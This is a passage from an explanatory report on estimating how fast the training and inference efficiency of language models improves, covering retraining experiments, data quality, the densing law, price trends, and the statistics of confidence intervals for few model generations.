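The Modern Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These FLOP figures are the Transformer's compute, so an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the Transformer at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. No LSTM run was that large, so the 26× figure relies on extrapolating the LSTM's curve.

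In the revised study, the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 falls with compute C as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. The ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute needed for the same loss therefore grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

A steeper curve can look like steady invention if developers also use more compute every year. Suppose the gain from a new method doubles with each tenfold increase in compute:

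- Year 1: the new method uses 10^20 FLOP, and the old one would need 10 times as much to match it.
- Year 3: the same new method uses 10^21 FLOP, and the old one would need 20 times as much to match it.

The gain has doubled in two years, which is a rate of 1.4× a year, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime.

This distorts only some kinds of estimate. In the example, the compute needed for any fixed score stays the same, so a line through the models that reach that score with the least compute would show no progress. The error arises in regressions that assume the curves for every year's methods are parallel, as in the perplexity study, and in the family-slope method, which holds k constant. Both would attribute some of the benefit of extra compute to the passage of time.

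### From small runs to 2.23× a year

To get an annual rate, the team extended its curves to the typical compute of notable models in each year, which reached about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025. At that scale, the estimated total gain over the LSTM is 21,400×. The Transformer contributes 846×, and a better balance between parameters and data contributes nearly 10×. The rest comes from the small refinements and an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which the team took from other studies.

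The better balance came from replacing Kaplan scaling, a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, with the later guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan scaling puts most extra compute into larger models. With 2 × 10^23 FLOP, it gives roughly 370 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, while the later guideline gives about 41 billion parameters and 820 billion tokens. The two rules diverge further as compute grows, so this gain also depends on scale.

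For 2012 to 2023, the experiments give a total of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year (6,930^(1/11)). The perplexity study's 22,000× is about 3.2 times as large. Better data may have contributed more than that 3.2×, because both totals are based on how well models predict ordinary text, and much of the work on data aims to improve performance on particular tasks.

The greatest weakness is the extrapolation. The largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the target of 10^23, and the LSTM runs stopped at least six below it. Nobody has trained an LSTM near the target, so no one knows whether its curve keeps the same slope. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent far more effort on scaling Transformers.

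The revised version of the study lowers the 2023 total to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, and tests how much the result depends on the two slopes. The team made the difference between the exponents 25% larger and smaller:

| How the team changed the slope | Total gain by 2023 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485× to 35,860× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Changing the exponent and nothing else | 17× to 2.16 million× | 1.3× to 3.8× |

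The first row is more reasonable because it keeps the curve close to the experimental data. The annual rates vary much less than the totals, since any error spreads over 11 years. But they depend on power laws holding far outside the range of the experiments, which this test can't check.

### What is left for Llama and Qwen

Open families could not gain much from either of the two large steps because Meta had already taken both with Llama 1. The Retro and Modern Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, so the refinements since 2017 don't seem to become much more valuable with scale.

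The rate therefore depends heavily on the older method used for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but its advantage over dense Transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress against them is zero. Dense Transformers are the more relevant baseline for comparing Llama generations. The experiments give little support for a gain of several times a year from architecture alone, though they leave out newer designs, better data and reinforcement learning.

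Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large runs. They classify rotary position encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent, and the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent.

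They tested some of these methods with nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training GPT-style models, at two model sizes. The compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. This fits the definition of compute-dependent, but matching the baseline isn't evidence of a large gain at the frontier.

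They estimate a gain of 20× to 50× for the Transformer, based on its original paper on machine translation. The smaller Transformer in that paper took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, while the best earlier model on one of the tasks took 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. Some of their other estimates use training speed instead of operation counts. For example, they infer a gain of about 11× for DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B from chip-hours, even though the two developers used different chips.

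These studies support the idea that hardware restrictions slow some kinds of progress more than others. A developer with few chips can still use compute-independent methods, but benefits less from methods that help only in large training runs.

### How much of the gain comes from data?

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include every gain that extra compute doesn't explain. AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this hides the most important cause, better data, and that forecasters should treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms. He thinks that few recent changes in architecture or training made a large difference, while developers moved from barely filtered web pages to text that closely matches the tasks in benchmarks.

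His main example is Qwen3, which he says performs far better than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. He also cites Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained largely on synthetic text, and spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written questions and answers, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers.

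Millidge says his case may be "just vibes". The Qwen3 example is suggestive but doesn't hold compute fixed. Qwen3-8B took about 20 times as much training compute as Llama 2 7B, mostly because Alibaba used 18 times as many tokens, so some of the improvement must come from the longer training. Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves.

Anson Ho finds the general argument plausible, for a reason that doesn't depend on Qwen3. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. The differences in architecture between the two models seem far too small to explain that. Distillation could explain part of it. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. But Ho isn't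 sure distillation explains enough of the gain, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress.

Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han did nearly this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections run from OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (heavily filtered web pages). Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and text collection, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

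| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Training recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

The total in the last row is the annual rate compounded over six years. It is well below 44×, the product of the two separate gains. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one compute level. But the joint gain suggests that their compute savings overlap considerably, like those of the refinements in the MIT experiments.

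This is the most direct evidence for Millidge's view, though only for small models and one kind of test. A small model has little capacity, so it may benefit more from careful filtering than a large one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, a problem for developers who train on tens of trillions of tokens. The choice of tests matters too. The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests contain mostly ordinary English prose, while The Pile includes code, patents and scientific papers. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on programming tests.

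The experiment also left out synthetic data, expert-written data and reinforcement learning, so the joint rate of 1.57× a year is a better estimate of what public recipes and web filtering contribute at small scale than of progress in Llama or Qwen.

If data accounts for most of the gain, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name, and Ho prefers "software progress". The annual rate can still correctly measure how much less compute a given score requires, but it has different implications. Other developers can reuse a better algorithm for almost any task, whereas data that helps with school mathematics may do little for history. Developers also can't keep improving their data indefinitely by filtering the same web pages. Future progress may then depend on how well synthetic text works and on how much developers will pay experts.

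### Parameter counts and the densing law

A developer usually publishes a model's parameter count even when the amount of training data is secret. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use it to define capability density:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density, the ratio of effective to actual parameters, is 3.

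The reference comes from models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, trained on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. A fitted scaling law predicts loss from parameters and data, and a fitted S-shaped curve predicts benchmark scores from loss. For any score, the two equations give the size that a reference model would need if it trained on 1 trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open base models released since Llama 1, using MMLU, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning problems), MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming exercises. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or 12× a year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later figure of 3.5 months, or about 11× a year. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B with 35% of the parameters, about four months after Mistral-7B was released.

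The measure holds benchmark performance fixed but does not limit training data. A developer can therefore raise density without saving training compute, by training a smaller model on more tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to larger and better datasets.

The published constants of the Chinchilla scaling law show how large this effect can be. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The law predicts the same loss for a model with about 82 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens:

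| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 82 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

If the larger model is the reference, the smaller one has a density of 10. Yet it took 1.5 times more training compute, and both models used the same methods. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B has far fewer parameters than Llama 2 70B but took almost as much training compute.

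The densing law is therefore better evidence about how quickly a given capability will fit on a laptop or phone than about training efficiency. The researchers also built the reference partly from the training text and larger models of MiniCPM, which Tsinghua University says the same team developed. MiniCPM-3-4B is one of the densest models in the study. A reference from another developer could give a different rate, though this overlap doesn't make the trend wrong.

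The rate also depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests how well 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall facts. Accuracy at a given parameter count rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would predict about 15 points a year if it applied to facts. Newer models reason better for their size but apparently don't store more facts per parameter, so a factual test would give a much slower rate than MATH or HumanEval, even for the same models.

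Compression doesn't reliably raise density either. Xiao and colleagues found that the pruned or distilled Llama 3.2 models were less dense than Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta derived them from. Of the compressed models they checked, only Google's Gemma 2 9B was denser than its larger original. They suspect developers didn't train the others for long enough after compressing them.

### What prices can measure

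Prices are public even for closed models, and they include the cost of long answers, which parameter counts don't reflect. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Hans Gundlach also led the MIT retraining study.

For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it processed and wrote during a test by the lowest price that any provider charged. They then fitted a regression:

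log(cost of running the test) = constant + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is the log-odds of the score, so β₂ gives the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. The GPQA Diamond data included 138 prices for 93 models. Among models on the frontier of price and performance, costs fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 a year on the OTIS Mock AIME.

A falling price can mean that the seller has accepted a smaller profit. To limit this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided the annual fall by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware:

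| Open-weight models included | GPQA Diamond (90% interval) | OTIS Mock AIME (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, before the hardware adjustment | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) |
| Frontier models, after the adjustment | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| All models, after the adjustment | 0.85× (0.4× to 1.7×) | 1.9× (1.0× to 3.6×) |

Their estimate of about 3× a year comes from the middle row. SWE-bench Verified had too few open-weight models for a comparable estimate.

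The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30% a year, which gives the factor of 1.43. But the source they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which implies a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise their two estimates to about 3.5× and 3.6×.

Limiting the sample to frontier models has a much larger effect. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate for all open-weight models is below 1×, meaning costs rose slightly after the hardware adjustment, though the interval is wide. Gundlach and colleagues argue, reasonably, that developers of non-frontier models had different goals, such as speed. But their filter removes any model that an earlier one beats on both score and price, so the remaining models would tend to show some decline in price even if models varied at random.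 A line through record lows in training compute would tend to decline for the same reason.

The rate also varies with the level of performance. When they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, costs fell 31× a year in the highest group and 1.7× in the lowest. They compare their 3× with a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware. If that gain took two years, it amounts to about 1.8× a year, close to the rate for the lowest group.

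### Why cheaper answers need not mean cheaper training

The computation needed to write an answer depends on the model's active parameters and the answer's length, not on the amount of training text. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B should therefore cost about the same to run per token, even though Llama 3 8B took almost nine times as much compute to train. In a study of prices, any improvement in Llama 3 8B's score over Llama 2 7B's would look like a pure efficiency gain.

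Developers often spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that reducing inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Distillation can also produce a small, cheap model whose price hardly reflects the compute used to train its teacher. In both cases, prices fall faster than training compute, which may even rise.

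Longer answers have the opposite effect. A new model may need less training compute than an old one for the same score but generate ten times as much text to reach it. Its cost per test might then barely fall, and prices would understate the gain in training efficiency. Better server software and competition between providers also affect prices, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

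Studies that compare prices per token leave out the effect of longer answers and usually find much faster declines. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. That is a 267-fold drop in 20 months, or about 29× a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite another estimate that ranges from about 10× to 1,000× a year, depending on the task. They think their own rates are lower partly because they count all the tokens in an answer, and partly because their data start later, after what may have been an unusually rapid early fall.

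Researchers disagree about whether the price-based estimate of 3× confirms the similar rate from the perplexity study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats them as agreeing, and gives the price estimate half the weight in its combined estimate of efficiency progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the similar numbers have different causes, and that prices fell mostly because ever better frontier models were distilled into small ones. The second view is more convincing for training compute, because prices don't show how much compute was used to train a model or its teacher. The price estimate's 90% interval on GPQA Diamond is also wide, from 1.5× to 6.8× a year, so it is consistent with almost any moderate rate.

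## How much confidence a handful of generations allows

Suppose a model family has five generations, released half a year apart. For each generation, a researcher estimates how much training compute it takes to reach the same score. A line fitted to the five estimates falls by one order of magnitude a year, which is a rate of 10× a year. The estimates typically miss the line by 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.

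Another five generations with the same underlying trend would have missed the line in different places and given a slightly different slope. The standard error measures how much the slope would typically vary:

standard error of the slope = s ÷ √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here s is the scatter around the line, t is a generation's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date. The five dates are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 years, and their squared distances from the average add up to 2.5. With s at 0.3 orders of magnitude, the standard error is 0.3 ÷ √2.5, or 0.19 orders of magnitude per year.

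For a 95% interval, the researcher multiplies the standard error by the t-multiplier. This is about 1.96 with hundreds of points, but larger with few, because few points give only a rough estimate of the scatter. Fitting a line uses two degrees of freedom, one for its height and one for its slope, so five generations leave three, and the multiplier is 3.18. A standard error of 0.19 then gives a margin of 0.19 × 3.18, or 0.60 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 4 in either direction. For a measured rate of 10× a year, the interval runs from 2.5× to 40×.

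| Generations | Span | Standard error | t-multiplier | Factor either way | Interval around 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, a year apart | 2 years | 0.21 | 12.7 | about 500 | 0.02× to 5,000× |
| 5, half a year apart | 2 years | 0.19 | 3.18 | 4 | 2.5× to 40× |
| 7, half a year apart | 3 years | 0.11 | 2.57 | 2 | 5× to 20× |

A rate of 0.02× would mean that the compute needed for the same score rose 50-fold every year, so three generations alone can't show that there was any progress. The standard error for three generations is almost the same as for five, because both sets cover two years. The huge difference in the final factor comes from the multiplier, because three points leave one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter and can easily line up by chance. If the researcher knew from other evidence that the scatter was 0.3, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the factor only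 2.6.

Two generations are enough to estimate a rate but not its uncertainty, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points and leaves no scatter to measure. To put an interval around the 46× a year between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, we have to borrow a scatter from elsewhere. If we use a scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude for each model, with 7.5 months between them, the 95% interval would run from about 2× to 1,000× a year.

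A scatter of 0.3 is a reasonable guess, though it may be too low. It roughly matches the error in compute estimates that Epoch AI labels Confident, whose 90% interval of half an order of magnitude either way implies a standard deviation of 0.3. The compute figures for the Llama flagships are more accurate than that, but scores have errors too. On GPQA Diamond, the limited number of questions alone adds an error equivalent to about a factor of 2 in compute. If both errors were 0.3, they would combine to 0.42, and the estimate from the five generations would be 10× a year, with an interval of 1.4× to 71×.

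The three Llama generations up to Llama 3.1 cover only 17 months. With a scatter of 0.3, their interval would extend by a factor of about 5,000 in either direction. A fourth generation nine months later would reduce that factor to about 6, mostly by adding a second degree of freedom.

### Models that share their errors

The formula assumes that the points deviate from the line independently of one another. Models in the same generation share data and a training recipe, so their deviations are correlated.

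If each of the five generations has three sizes, a regression that treats the 15 models as independent gives an interval of a factor of 1.7 either way, instead of 4. That would be right if the three sizes had unrelated errors. If the whole error is common to the generation, 15 models give no more information than five, and the factor stays at 4. If half the variance is common, the factor is 3.1. It is safer to average over the sizes and treat each generation as one observation.

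Overlapping ranges of scores or compute create the same problem, because one model contributes to several estimates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues use 19 levels of training compute, each 0.3 orders of magnitude wide, but many of their centres are only 0.1 apart. At most seven of the 19 are separate from one another. The two highest levels each contain three models and give the same yearly rise in capability, 1.2 units, so they probably contain the same three models.

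Averaging overlapping estimates reduces the error much less than averaging the same number of independent ones. The average of nine independent slopes would have a third of the standard error of a single slope. If each pair of slopes had a correlation of 0.5, the average would have three quarters of a single slope's standard error, which is slightly worse than averaging two independent slopes. Scher's lines at different scores overlap because they share models, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between nine separate measurements would be.

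A capability index adds another shared error, because a single fit produces all the scores. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make its capability estimates too high for the models tested on them. Those are mostly the newest models, so the error would make progress look faster, and including more models wouldn't average it out.

### The cheapest model is often the most underestimated

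Choosing the model with the least compute at each date also favors models whose compute has been underestimated. A small simulation shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose twelve models with the same score come out over a year, one a month, and each took exactly 10^24 FLOP to train, so there was no algorithmic progress. The database records each model's training compute with a random error of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The errors below come from the decimals of √2, read two digits at a time as percentiles of a normal distribution, so anyone can reproduce them.

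| Month | Recorded compute (10^23 FLOP) | Record low? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | yes |
| 2 | 8.7 | no |
| 3 | 4.6 | yes |
| 4 | 11.1 | no |
| 5 | 6.0 | no |
| 6 | 15.3 | no |
| 7 | 4.0 | yes |
| 8 | 10.0 | no |
| 9 | 9.7 | no |
| 10 | 17.9 | no |
| 11 | 5.0 | no |
| 12 | 22.5 | no |

A line fitted to only the three record lows in training compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 4 a year, while one fitted to all twelve models rises slightly, by an amount well within the error.

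This draw is fairly typical. On average, the lowest of twelve such figures is 3.1 times too low, while the first figure is about right. With errors as large as those of Epoch AI's "Likely" label, the lowest would be about ten times too low. The annual bias is smaller over a longer period. Twelve more models in a second year would lower the record by only another factor of 1.25 on average, so the false progress over the two years would be about 2× a year. The bias is also smaller when real progress is fast, because then only the most recent models have a realistic chance of setting the record.

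A researcher can introduce the same bias within a single family. Suppose the older generation has three sizes and the newer one has eight, and the researcher compares the most efficient model from each. If the errors are independent, having more models to choose from in the newer generation multiplies the measured gain by about 1.5. Choosing the models by a fixed rule, such as the largest size in each generation, avoids this bias.

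### What narrows the interval

Waiting for a longer record narrows the confidence interval more than adding models to the same period. If the five generations covered four years instead of two, the standard error would halve and the 95% interval would be a factor of 2 either way. Nine generations within the original two years would give a factor of 2.3.

A longer span has its own drawback, since the rate may change along the way. A line fitted from 2022 to 2026 would average the rates before and after reasoning models arrived. No single benchmark would have separated models for the whole period, so the researcher would also have to use an index, with its common errors.

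Refitting the line with one generation left out at a time shows how much the estimated rate depends on each. The oldest and newest generations affect it most. If the compute figure for the newest of the five were three times too low, a true rate of 10× a year would appear as about 15×, but the same error in the middle generation wouldn't change the estimate. The researcher should leave out all of a generation's sizes together, because they may share the same error. As with Scher's lines, a stable result can't rule out an error shared by all the newer generations.

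Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times on random selections of benchmarks, and the yearly rise in frontier capability was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the refits. If the family slope and the growth in compute stay at their central values, that range corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 3× to 10× a year. The choice of benchmarks alone can therefore change the central estimate of 6× substantially, and error in the family slope adds further uncertainty.

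### Borrowing strength from other families

Combining data from several families can narrow the intervals in two ways. Suppose three families each have three generations, a year apart. Fitted separately, each family has an interval of a factor of 500. If all three have the same amount of scatter, a researcher can estimate it from all of them together, which gives three degrees of freedom instead of one and shrinks each family's interval to a factor of 4.7. If the families also improve at the same rate, a single slope fitted to all nine generations has an interval of a factor of about 2.

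Assuming that all developers improve at exactly the same rate is too strong. Partial pooling is a compromise, in which each family has its own rate but noisy estimates move towards the average:

pooled slope = w × family's own slope + (1 − w) × average slope
w = τ² ÷ (τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is how much the true slopes differ between families. Suppose one family has a measured rate of 40× a year, the average across families is 6×, and τ is 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the family's slope has a standard error of 0.6, w is 0.2 and the pooled rate is about 9×. If the standard error is 0.2 instead, the family's own data count for more, and the pooled rate is about 23×.

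Pooling the families is probably the best use of a few short series, but three families provide very little information about τ, the spread between families, so the result depends on what the researcher assumes about it. Families also aren't fully independent, because developers copy each other's methods and train on the outputs of each other's models. Pooling also doesn't remove the bias from hidden differences in quality.

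### Why the bootstrap fails with three clusters

To estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, the researcher resamples the dataset with replacement, refits the line, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the results vary. Because related models share errors, each draw should take whole clusters, such as all the sizes of one Llama generation.

A bootstrap that resamples three clusters can produce only ten different datasets. It draws the lowest cluster all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest cluster to the highest. For the three Llama slopes that Ho and colleagues average, that interval would be 0.12 to 0.20, while the t-multiplier gives 0.06 to 0.27. The bootstrap interval is narrower only because resampling can't produce a slope more extreme than the three already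 in the data.

Economists often use the wild bootstrap when they have few clusters. It keeps every cluster but randomly chooses whether to reverse the signs of all the residuals in each one. Three clusters allow eight patterns of signs, and each pattern has a mirror image that is equally extreme, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 25%. The minimum is about 6% with five clusters and about 3% with six. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) reaches matching limits in a more complicated setting, where the test can detect an effect at the 10% level with at least five informative clusters and at the 5% level with at least six.

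Even with enough clusters, the wild bootstrap may be valid only if the clusters are similar. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a survey of related methods, notes that with few clusters the bootstrap appears to be valid only under rather restrictive conditions on how similar the explanatory variables are across clusters. Model families seldom meet such conditions because each covers a different range of compute.

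### From scattered estimates to one range

No single dataset is enough to answer the question, so analysts combine the studies by judgement. For training compute, Anson Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Scher's is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the intervals of the observational studies he collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because different methods all suggest it is possible and he doubts that this is a coincidence. Estimates from computer vision and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also support such a rate.

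None of these studies fully captures improvements in post-training, which is a reason to guess higher than most of their central estimates. The direct evidence on these improvements is thin. Epoch AI lists a 2023 study in which individual post-training techniques were usually worth 5× to 30×, and an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Ho also makes a small deduction for tuning to benchmarks, but he doesn't use a formula to reach his figure of 10×.

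The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four mainly pre-training studies in Ho's list take their compute figures from Epoch AI and include many of the same models. His wide interval seems appropriate. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval would be about 0.85× to 117×, which doesn't quite rule out zero progress.

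Scher's central rate is twice Ho's, but the difference is small compared with either interval. We should also expect Scher's rate to be somewhat higher because he estimates catch-up progress specifically, which includes savings from distillation.

### Tadepalli's weighted average

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses an explicit formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026. He takes the natural logarithm of four published annual rates and averages them with fixed weights:

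| Evidence | Annual rate | Natural logarithm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of open-weight models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute at fixed perplexity | 2.7× | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Retraining experiments, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Image classification on ImageNet | 2.5× | 0.92 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, or about 2.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 7.5×. That is far below Ho's and Scher's central rates, mainly because Tadepalli models how much research a fixed stock of chips can do by running AI systems, so he needs the fall in compute for running a model, not for training it. Prices are the closest available evidence of that fall. The other three sources are a cross-check, and none of them measures catch-up in training compute among recent language models.

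The retraining figure also lowers the average. Tadepalli divides the experiments' total gain of 6,930× by the 2,700× that depends on scale, which leaves 2.6× over 11 years. Excluding the scale-dependent part is defensible in a model that holds computing power fixed. Without this source, the other three would average about 3.0× a year. Replacing it with the 6× that Ho and colleagues estimate from the Llama slopes would give 3.3×. The pooled rate stays near 3× either way because prices have so much of the weight.

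The interval is too narrow to reflect the disagreement between the sources. Tadepalli averages the uncertainty that each source reports, but doesn't add anything for how far apart the sources are. As a result, one of the four rates he used falls below the interval's lower end of 1.5×. For the perplexity study, he also uses the narrower of the preprint's two intervals, which assumes that the preprint's preferred equation is right.

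Tadepalli uses the rate to ask whether AI research could become self-accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. In his model, one of the two conditions for this is that efficiency grows faster than the research effort going into it. He estimates that research staff at leading developers grows about 2.4× a year, so the central efficiency rate of 2.5× barely meets the condition. He drew 200,000 random combinations of his six inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this isn't the probability that AI research will become self-accelerating.

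Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in that outcome on average, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The remaining variance comes from interactions between the efficiency rate and the other inputs. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. The break-even rate is close to 2.4× a year, so it matters a great deal whether the true rate is 2× or 4×, and a few generations of one model family aren't enough to tell which.

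### What a published rate should state

A published rate should come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation:

- **Measure:** the test or index and its version, who ran it, whether the models were base or tuned versions, and how much text they could generate per answer.
- **Threshold:** the fixed score or range of scores, and how the analysis treated models that scored well above it.
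- **Models:** every model behind the estimate, with its size and release date.
- **Generations:** the number of separate training recipes, since this is usually much smaller than the number of models.
- **Span:** the time between the oldest and newest models, and the total gain before conversion to an annual rate.
- **Compute source:** whether each figure comes from the developer, from parameters and tokens or from hardware, how uncertain it is, and whether it includes teacher models and post-training.
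- **Interval:** its level, the method behind it, and which errors it covers. A range across several estimates needs a different label from a confidence interval.
- **Exclusions:** any distilled models, reasoning models or outliers that the researcher left out, and the rate with them included.
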